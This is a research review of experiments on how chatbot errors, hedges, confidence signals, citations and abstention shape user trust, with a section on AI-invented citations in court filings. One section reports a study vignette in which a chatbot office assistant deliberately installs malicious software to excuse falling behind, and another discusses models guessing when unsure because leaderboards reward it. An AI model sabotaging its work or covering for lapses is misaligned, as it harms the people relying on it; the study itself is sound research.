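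The warned participants wrote more than the others and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring ChatGPT. Both warnings about partisan bias weakened persuasion significantly more than a message that mentioned bias in general and said AI companies try to correct it. On political questions, people may care more about which side they think a chatbot favors than about whether it is imperfect.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for the third premise, because participants read an accusation of bias rather than seeing ChatGPT make a mistake. An accusation of bias suggests that a chatbot will be wrong in a particular direction, which is a good reason to discount what it says in favor of that side. A wrong date or a misattributed quote suggests carelessness, and might lower trust in all its answers a little.

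*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) adds evidence that trust in AI can fall without any factual error. Participants talked with chatbots that appeared to be on their own political side or the other one. Afterwards, they trusted AI less if the chatbot's opinions did not match its apparent side than if it appeared to be on their side and agreed with them. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

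Other recent experiments on contested subjects did not measure whether people trust a chatbot's correct answers less after noticing an error. He and colleagues measured how wrong fact checks changed people's trust in headlines, not in the chatbot's later answers. In their 2026 experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues measured trust in AI before they revealed that GPT-4o had misled people.

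A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show people a wrong answer that a chatbot actually gave about an election or a vaccine, and reveal the error to half of them. Everyone would then rate how much they trust several correct answers, some on the same topic, some on another contested topic and some on an undisputed one. The difference between the two groups' ratings would show how much the error lowered trust in correct answers and how far that effect extended to other topics.

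Whether a noticed error lowers trust in correct answers probably depends partly on where the correction comes from. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), an experiment with 120 people, compared three ways of correcting a social chatbot's error: a retraction on a web page, a correction by an expert chatbot and a correction by the chatbot itself. The chatbot's credibility was undamaged only when it corrected itself.

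On contested questions, some participants would reject the correction and might then trust the researchers less and the chatbot more. The experiment would therefore have to record whether each participant accepted that the answer was wrong, because averaging across all participants could hide a large loss of trust among those who did.

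## Whether distrust spreads to other systems and to cited sources

A user who catches ChatGPT in an error may also become warier of Gemini, or of the newspaper that ChatGPT cited. If so, accurate chatbots would lose users because of inaccurate ones, and publishers would lose readers over mistakes they didn't make.

People's expectations of an AI system carry over from one task to another, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) confirmed in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The best evidence on whether expectations also carry over between systems comes from research on government algorithms.

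### From one algorithm to another

In 2016, Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate disabled residents' home care hours, and it cut one woman's from 56 a week to 32. For *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) showed 205 people a news article about her case. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

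The researchers found the same pattern throughout 13 studies, most of them about welfare benefits, with 3,724 participants in total. They registered their plans for all 13 in advance. The gap between algorithms and people was usually between half a point and one point. It appeared in samples matched to the US population and among people who worked or had trained in technology. It did not vary with participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge. The gap was larger among people who were uncomfortable with new technology, and it was not significant among those most at ease with it.

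People expected more errors from the second algorithm than from the second person. But every group in these studies read about a failure, so the results don't show how much that news lowered their trust in either.

### Seeing algorithms as all alike

Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as a group they don't belong to, whose members are much alike, so they take one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others. People know from experience how much other people vary, so they infer less about other officials from one official's mistake.

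In one study, some participants rated how similar algorithms doing this kind of work were to each other, and others rated how similar people doing it were to each other. Algorithms averaged 5.60 and people 4.46, and this difference statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected errors. But participants rated the similarity after predicting the errors, so some may have been justifying their predictions.

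A further experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers told some participants that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. The gap between algorithms and people then almost disappeared (4.64 compared with 4.45), but it remained large among participants who were not told this (5.28 compared with 4.39). If people only expected algorithms to be worse at the job, the description should have made little difference. However, the description was a strong hint, because it came close to telling participants that one algorithm's failure did not predict another's.

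The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Participants rated this arrangement 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm working alone and 4.60 for a person. The researchers conclude that human oversight prevents the transfer. But participants may have distrusted the algorithm as much as before and given a lower rating because they expected the person to catch its errors.

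It would be reasonable for some distrust to spread from one chatbot to others, because they are trained on similar text and search the same web. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested repeated the same false story about a Moldovan politician. Someone who catches one chatbot repeating a planted story therefore has good reason to doubt the others' answers about it. But the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind varied widely in the EBU study, from 30% for Perplexity to 76% for Gemini, according to *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025). A user who judged Perplexity by Gemini's record would be much too pessimistic.

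How far distrust spreads may depend on whether users think of ChatGPT as an AI system or as a company's product. In another study, Longoni and colleagues compared a failure by an algorithm, a person or a brand. Participants rated the chance of a similar failure by another algorithm at 5.14, by another person at 4.46 and by another brand at 4.21. They mostly blamed the brand's failure on its staff. By the same logic, a headline saying "AI" got an election date wrong could reduce trust in every chatbot, while one saying OpenAI got it wrong might reduce trust mainly in ChatGPT.

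### Avoiding a service that uses AI

Three of the studies also asked whether people would still use a public service. Participants read that an algorithm or a person at one agency had got most decisions wrong. They then imagined that a different agency, in their own state, used an algorithm or a person for the same work, and rated how likely they were to apply. In the table, higher numbers mean more expected errors and more reluctance to apply, both on seven-point scales.

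| Service | Expected errors: algorithm | Expected errors: person | Reluctance to apply: algorithm | Reluctance to apply: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.77 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Aid for families with children | 5.24 | 4.24 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 5.32 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

People were consistently more reluctant to apply when an algorithm would handle their case, but expected errors accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the difference. Much of the rest may be a preference for dealing with a person, which participants could have had before reading about any failure. Even with an algorithm in charge, the average participant was slightly more likely than not to apply for either kind of benefit.

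These are also statements about what people would do in an imagined situation, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. In the parenting study by Dreyfuss and Raux, many participants chose a link to the chatbot, but few went on to use it. Someone who needs disability benefits has a strong reason to apply regardless of who does the calculations.

None of these studies tested a chatbot. The closest system, in the consumer protection study, was a "natural language processing algorithm" that sorted written complaints, and its errors were serious and undisputed. Longoni and colleagues leave open what happens when it is unclear whether a decision was wrong, as is usually the case when a chatbot answers a contested question.

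### One misbehaving chatbot

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether a chatbot's wrongdoing, rather than its factual errors, affects how people judge other chatbots. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. In a neutral version, the assistant installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely other assistants of the same kind were to behave immorally, for example by breaking the law. In a second study, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general.

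| Group that participants rated | Likelihood of immoral behaviour (1 to 7), after neutral story | After sabotage story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One chatbot's sabotage lowered people's opinion of chatbot assistants in general, and one AI's sabotage lowered their opinion of all AIs. The sabotage also lowered their opinion of human assistants, and the difference between chatbots and people in the first study was not statistically significant. Manoli and colleagues see this as in tension with the work on government algorithms, but the conflict is slight, because the effect was larger for chatbots and the difference only narrowly missed significance.

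In the second study, the human Ezal's sabotage had no detectable effect on opinions of humanity. The researchers call this a double standard, because participants held one AI's behaviour against all AIs. But participants already thought humans fairly likely to behave badly, so they had little to learn from one more case. After reading about the AI's sabotage, they still rated AIs less likely than humans to act immorally.

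Unlike deliberate sabotage, which is evidence about motives, an outdated ballot deadline is evidence about competence. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a factual error by one chatbot lowers trust in another chatbot's correct answers. Both lines of research make this effect plausible, but neither indicates how large it would be.

### Blaming the source

A chatbot's answer often names a newspaper or broadcaster, and a reader who spots an error may blame the outlet. Ponsford reports that in a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK, 35% agreed that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news. When asked who should ensure that AI answers are accurate, 36% named AI companies and 31% named the government or regulators. Another 23% said that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even if an AI summary introduced the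 error.

The BBC concludes that such errors can also make people trust the named outlet less. That may be true, but a question about responsibility doesn't measure trust. Someone might want the BBC to police how chatbots use its articles and still trust its journalism as much as before. The share of people who blame publishers seems to depend on the wording of the question, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys, so 35% may be too high. The BBC also has an interest in the matter, because chatbots compete with it for readers.

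People's stated trust in a source can also differ from how much they rely on it. Without feedback, participants in the study by Jones and colleagues rated an error-prone model as less reliable but followed it just as often. Similarly, a reader who blames a newspaper for a chatbot's mistake could keep reading the newspaper.

Readers can often blame the wrong outlet for a model's mistake. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini named a satirical segment on Radio France as its source but linked to a video from The Telegraph. A reader who spotted a mistake in the answer could have blamed either organisation. When asked whether Turkey was in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article about enlargement goals for 2040. A reader who opened the link might have concluded that Wikipedia had deleted the article.

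Opening the link would often show that the outlet was not at fault, but hardly anyone did so in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Most readers therefore can't tell whether the outlet or the chatbot made the mistake. Sometimes the outlet did, as when The Telegraph and News.com.au ran the false story about a Chinese cargo plane, and in such cases the outlet deserves to lose trust.

Longoni and colleagues tested a related question in an experiment, whether failures harm the institutions that use AI. They told 200 people that an algorithm or a person working for one police department had failed in efforts to prevent child abuse. Participants then rated how much they would trust a different department that used an algorithm or a person for this work. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department with an algorithm and 4.02 for the one with a person. Some of this large difference probably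 reflects unease about leaving child protection to software. Readers also have less reason to blame a newspaper that a chatbot cites, because the newspaper didn't choose to appear in the answer, while the police choose their tools.

### General warnings and true information

Some people worry that distrust could spread to information in general. In the press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU's deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, said that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". The press release gives no evidence for this claim. Experiments with warnings partly test it, because people who see a general warning learn that AI makes mistakes but not which answers are wrong.

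For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write a true answer to each of 54 general questions, along with a subtly false version and a blatantly false one. For example, one true answer described something as white, while the subtly false version called it a "pale violet hue" and the blatantly false one called it neon green. Each of 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each type. For about half the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information.

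| Type of answer | Rated accuracy without warning (1 to 5) | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more sceptical of false answers and left their ratings of true ones almost unchanged. Participants still missed many errors. The share of subtly false answers they rated as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, and the share of blatantly false ones from 48% to 57%. The warning had no significant effect on how often people clicked "like" or "share" on false answers.

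The published statistics imply that the warning could have lowered ratings of true answers by up to about 0.08 points without the experiment detecting it. Even a drop that small could matter in practice, because two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false and real chatbots are right far more often. If one answer in ten were blatantly false and the rest true, a drop of just 0.03 points for the true answers would cancel out the whole benefit of the warning, assuming that underrating a true answer is as bad as overrating a false one by the same amount.

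Nahar and colleagues also left out polarising topics such as politics and religion. Their participants could partly tell true answers from false ones even without a warning, so a reminder to be careful could build on that ability. But if a voter has no idea when a registration deadline falls, a warning would either lower their belief in right and wrong dates alike or have no effect.

Labels on news headlines do seem to have this indiscriminate effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label "AI-generated" lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines, whether a person or an AI system had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "False" label, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*. Gilardi suggests that readers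 assumed an AI system had written the headlines without human supervision. This fits the finding that a human decision-maker reassured people about government algorithms.

The label may be a headline reader's first sign that AI was involved. But Nahar and colleagues presented all their answers in ChatGPT's colours and format, so many participants in both groups probably recognised a chatbot's work, and the warning served only as a reminder that it could be wrong. Regular chatbot users may pay even less attention to such reminders. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small study of 52 people, Todkar (2026) found that some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

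Disclosing that AI wrote a political message may not matter much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer. Labels may have affected headlines but not these arguments because readers can judge an argument on its merits, but usually have to take a headline on trust.

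In an experiment by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party weakened its economic corrections more than a message about bias in general did. The standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is closer to the general message, so it is less likely than a politician's claim that the chatbot favours the other side to turn people against correct answers.

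## Whether confidence, citations and abstention help users tell right from wrong

Users who catch a chatbot in an error could still trust its correct answers if they could tell which answers were doubtful. How confident an answer sounds and what sources it cites might help them tell. A chatbot can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. These signals help only if they differ between right and wrong answers and users respond to the difference.

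### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and marks every answer "70% sure". Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the label doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, since the 30 wrong answers have the same label as the 70 right ones.

Suppose another model also gets 70 of 100 answers right, but marks 50 answers "90% sure" and 50 answers "50% sure". It gets 45 right in the 90% group and 25 right in the 50% group. This model is just as well calibrated, and a user who checked only the answers marked 50% would catch 25 of the 30 errors. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

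Researchers often measure discrimination with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always says 70% scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the other model scores 0.74. A model can also have perfect discrimination and poor calibration. If it marked every right answer "99% sure" and every wrong one "95% sure", its AUC would be 1, but a user who took the percentages at face value would believe all its answers.

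### What users infer from the wording

Chatbots don't normally display their confidence as a percentage, so users have to judge from the text how far to trust an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then showed 122 people the answers with the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

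| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but their text gave users little of this information. On the multiple-choice questions, users also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the overestimate may be larger than it would be with an ordinary mix of questions.

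In a further experiment with 179 people, the models' explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Users' estimates of how likely an answer was to be right closely followed this wording. Their estimates were also higher when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

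When Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, users' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout. The better estimates also did not help participants answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves, and knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to people who can't find the right one.

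Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers with "I'm pretty sure it's" but 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's", though the two phrases mean almost the same thing. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so each is a rough estimate.

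Simple confidence labels help users tell right advice from wrong if the labels are accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was right half the time. On eight puzzles, the system labelled correct advice as high confidence or wrong advice as low confidence, and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

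When the system expressed low confidence in correct advice, most participants who had first answered such a puzzle wrongly still got it wrong. When it expressed high confidence in correct advice, most of those who had started out wrong switched to the right answer. But in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, high confidence in wrong advice did lasting damage to trust.

Another idea is to show users several answers to the same question so they can see whether the answers agree. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tried this with ten answers at a time and found no statistically significant effect, but had only 19 participants. Some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy. One thought that answers with different facts showed how knowledgeable the model was.

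### "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with a phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems".

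When the AI's answers contained no hedges, participants agreed with 80.9% of them and got 63.9% of the questions right. When the answers included "I'm not sure", agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%. The effects of "It's not clear" were smaller and not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising given how often the AI was wrong.

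The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the AI answer was right and when it was wrong. The rows with hedges include only AI answers that contained a hedge.

| What participants saw | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answer, in the group with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answer with "I'm not sure, but" | 89.2% | 52.0% |
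| AI answer with "It's not clear, but" | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people check. In the "I'm not sure" group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

Random hedges would be less useful on a more accurate chatbot. Within the "I'm not sure" group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 8 points when the AI answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the answer was right. These figures imply that if a chatbot were right nine times out of ten, hedging at random would lower users' accuracy on the hedged answers by about two points. The estimates are imprecise and come from an unplanned analysis, but they illustrate why a chatbot that is usually right needs to hedge selectively.

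Hedging also made people less willing to use the system. In the "I'm not sure" group, stated willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while opinions of its trustworthiness hardly changed. One participant called its answers "very non-committal". Most participants in the two hedging groups thought the system hedged because it had trouble answering the question, but a few suspected it was avoiding liability.

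### Hedges on contested questions

The experiments by Steyvers, Kim and Fregosi used questions with settled, uncontroversial answers. On a contested question, saying "It's not clear" instead of "I'm not sure" can make the answer false. For example, "It's not clear whether vaccines cause autism" misstates the evidence.

Kim and colleagues found that readers partly notice the difference between "It's not clear" and "I'm not sure". In the "It's not clear" group, 51.5% of participants attributed the hedges to conflicting information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% in the "I'm not sure" group. The "I'm not sure" group more often blamed the system (20.7% compared with 7.4%). A developer who wants a chatbot to express doubt without making a settled question look open should therefore prefer "I'm not sure". In *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) similarly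 argues that a chatbot should give authoritative guidance on vaccine safety rather than "both sides", though she also argues that models that clearly express uncertainty deserve recognition for responsible design.

At least one large study has tested signals of confidence on contested questions. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, including whether gun control reduces crime, whether immigration takes jobs and how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw coloured highlighting that supposedly showed the AI system's confidence in each passage, from orange for low to green for high.

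Overall, highlighting made people trust the answers less. By topic, the drop was statistically significant for inflation, tax, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not for gun control, immigration, police oversight or jobs lost to AI. This doesn't show that people react differently on those four topics, because an effect can be significant on one topic and narrowly miss significance on another.

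Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support this, because participants saw orange highlighting (low confidence) alone or with green (high confidence), but never green alone. The orange passages could account for the whole drop in trust, which was smaller when the answer also had green ones. Participants also rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they trusted the green passages more than the orange ones, which is necessary for the highlighting to be useful.

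### Citations

A citation lets readers check a claim, but it can also reassure readers who never open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website that gave short answers from GPT-4. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations were either relevant search results or links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

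People trusted answers more when they had citations, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so some readers noticed the mismatch. But people checked citations on just under 10% of the answers that had them (193 of 1,976), and checking only meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). Checking seems to have removed the trust that random citations added, although people who check may have been more sceptical to begin with.

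Li and Aral also tested links, and found that valid and invalid ones increased trust by the same amount. The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of bad citation. A web address from someone else's question looks wrong as soon as a reader sees it, but Li and Aral's invalid links included broken and invented ones, which a reader might have to click to recognize as bad.

Some people treat the links as confirmation without reading the pages. One of Kim's participants assumed an AI answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it. Participants who saw AI answers said they had based about two-thirds of their own answers on reading the linked sources, but they clicked a link for only about a third of the questions.

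The researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found no support in the cited sources for about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. A reader who trusts every claim with a link will therefore be right most of the time, but they will have to open the links to find the exceptions. In Li and Aral's experiment, participants who saw links did click more and spend longer on the answers.

Links may reassure people less on contested questions. They significantly increased trust in answers about police oversight, inflation and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about gun control, immigration, tax, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political questions more than other answers, even after accounting for citations. They suggest that participants tended to phrase political questions in ways that fitted their existing views, and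 so often got answers that agreed with those views.

Neither experiment varied the political leaning of the cited outlets, so neither can show whether a conservative trusts an answer less when it cites The Guardian. In the closest test, by He and colleagues, partisans mostly accepted correct verdicts even from a chatbot that searched the other side's outlets. This suggests that citing those outlets does not usually cause people to reject a correct answer.

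### Fewer errors or fewer answers

When a model declines to answer questions it is likely to get wrong, users have fewer errors to spot, but they also miss some correct answers. The table shows this trade-off for a model that would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all.

| What the model does | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among answers given | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
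| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 40 |
| Abstains on 40 questions at random | 42 | 18 | 40 | 30% | 24 |
| Abstains on the 40 least certain answers | 52 | 8 | 40 | 13% | 44 |

Abstaining on the least certain answers removes 22 errors and 18 correct answers, which cuts the error rate from 30% to 13%. Random abstention leaves the error rate unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from the model's certainty, which tends to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would still rank the model lower for abstaining, because its score would fall from 70 to 52. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive to guess.

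AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, removes this incentive. It asks factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so wrong answers lower the score but abstentions don't.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. This implies that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or answers only partly on the other 9%. So when even the leading model doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains or answers partly.

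The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Readers could mistake this for the share of all answers that are wrong. In the example above, the model that answers everything has a hallucination rate of 100%, and random abstention cuts it to 31% without making the remaining answers more reliable. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%, and a model that knows little can achieve a low rate by declining most questions.

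The best scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, leading models scored "only slightly above 0" (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By August 2026 the top score was 43. Artificial Analysis (2026) then corrected some faulty questions and removed others that had become too easy, and the removals lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on this revised version, so easier questions don't explain the improvement.

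A newer model isn't always more cautious. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Because the net score gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, the extra correct answers must have outnumbered the extra errors. The older model might still have been better for a user who is harmed more by a wrong answer than helped by a correct one.

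In Kim and colleagues' study, a correct AI answer without a hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 11 points compared with seeing no AI answer, and a wrong one lowered it by about 32. These figures roughly imply that an answer must be at least 75% likely to be right to help more than it harms. Starting the answer with "I'm not sure, but" lowers that threshold to about 53%, because people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it was hedged. These thresholds apply only to people who can look things up, since participants without AI searched the internet for more than nine in ten of their answers. Those participants also never saw a chatbot decline to answer, which might affect people differently from having no AI.

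### Abstention on contested questions

AA-Omniscience measures recall of facts, so its scores don't show how well models choose when to abstain on contested questions. No published experiment appears to have tested whether declining to answer such a question protects users' trust in a chatbot's other answers or looks evasive to them.

Refusing questions by topic is a poor way to signal doubt. When Google stopped writing AI summaries for many election questions, users lost correct answers along with wrong ones and, much as with random abstention, learned nothing about which answers were doubtful. Chatbots refuted most of the familiar election falsehoods in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, so refusing all election questions would remove many of their most reliable answers.

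When the evidence is unsettled, as it is on the minimum wage, an accurate description of the disagreement is often more useful than "I don't know." A benchmark with one right answer per question has no category for that description and might count it as an abstention.

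## What high-stakes use requires and what stands in its way

The argument's fourth premise is that lowered trust keeps language models out of high-stakes work. This could be wrong if people use the models for such work despite the errors, or if they hold back for reasons other than distrust, such as the effort of checking or the risk of a lawsuit. Courts and clinics provide evidence of both.

### How rare errors have to be

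If each chatbot answer saves its user an amount B in time or fees, and each wrong answer the user accepts costs L, then using the answers unchecked gains B − eL per answer on average, where e is the share of answers that are wrong. This gain is positive only if e is below B/L. For example, if a paralegal saved £10 per answer and lost £5,000 on each accepted error (both figures are invented), the error rate would have to be below 0.2%, or one wrong answer in 500.

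Hardly any audit of chatbots on elections, news or health has found an error rate below 0.2%. Even an audit that found no errors would seldom show that the true rate is that low, because a tester needs about 1,500 answers without an error to be 95% confident of it.

The paralegal could check every answer. If a check costs c and catches a share s of the errors, the average gain is:

gain per answer = B − c − e(1 − s)L

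A £6 check leaves £4 of the £10, enough to cover one missed error in every 1,250 answers. The table shows how good the checks must be for the chatbot to be worth using.

| Error rate of the chatbot | Share of errors the checks must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 60% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 98.4% |
| 12% (English answers on voting rules in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit) | 99.3% |
| 20% (news answers in the EBU study) | 99.6% |

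At an error rate of 5%, using the chatbot without checks would leave the paralegal £240 worse off per answer. Checks that caught 90% of errors would cut the loss to £21, but the paralegal would still be better off not using the chatbot.

At that rate, 19 of every 20 checks confirm a correct answer. The paralegal spends £120 to find one error, including £114 on checking correct answers. Errors therefore make correct answers more expensive even for someone whose trust is perfectly calibrated, so the paralegal could stop using the chatbot without becoming unduly suspicious of it.

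Checking only the doubtful answers would save time if the chatbot could identify them. Suppose it flagged a tenth of its answers, and the paralegal checked only those and caught every error among them. At an error rate of 5%, the flagged answers would have to contain over 96% of the errors for this to be worthwhile. That requires an AUC of at least 0.9, but the internal confidence of the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78.

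All these thresholds depend on the stakes. If an accepted error cost £50 instead of £5,000, the paralegal could use the answers unchecked at any error rate below 20%. The same chatbot may therefore be accurate enough for a first draft but far too unreliable for the document that goes to the judge.

### Checking citations in court

A legal citation should be easy to check, because a case either exists or doesn't. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

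The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace of about 200 for the quarter, though he may find more decisions later. He largely credits better models and tools for the decline and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. Nobody can calculate an error rate from his count, because it leaves out invented citations that no judge noticed, and because the number of filings that lawyers and litigants wrote with AI is unknown.

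UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that people without a lawyer were responsible for about 60% of the 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June. The other 40% came from lawyers, who know how to look up a case and have a duty to do so. Most of the people who submitted invented material had used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). But specialist software doesn't remove the need to check. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 case in which a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research company Westlaw.

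The problem appears smaller in Britain, though that may be because fewer people have counted cases there. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases that year involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI system had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

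Sometimes nobody catches the error until after a decision. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in that case as having used AI, and the false material included two invented cases. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award for a similar reason.

Of the 50 latest entries in the database in early May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case. Six involved only false quotations or misrepresented rulings. This probably reflects what courts catch more than what AI gets wrong. A judge can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the argument. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor, worries that AI may cite only real cases and "still craft a kind of argument that really shouldn't be relied upon" (Focal News, *Stanford Study Finds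 AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*, 2026).

Software could do the simplest checks with almost no human effort. Charlotin has developed an automated reference checker, and *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, considers whether such tools could spare courts some of the work. In the paralegal's calculation, this would reduce the effort of checking for invented cases much more than the effort of checking for misused ones.

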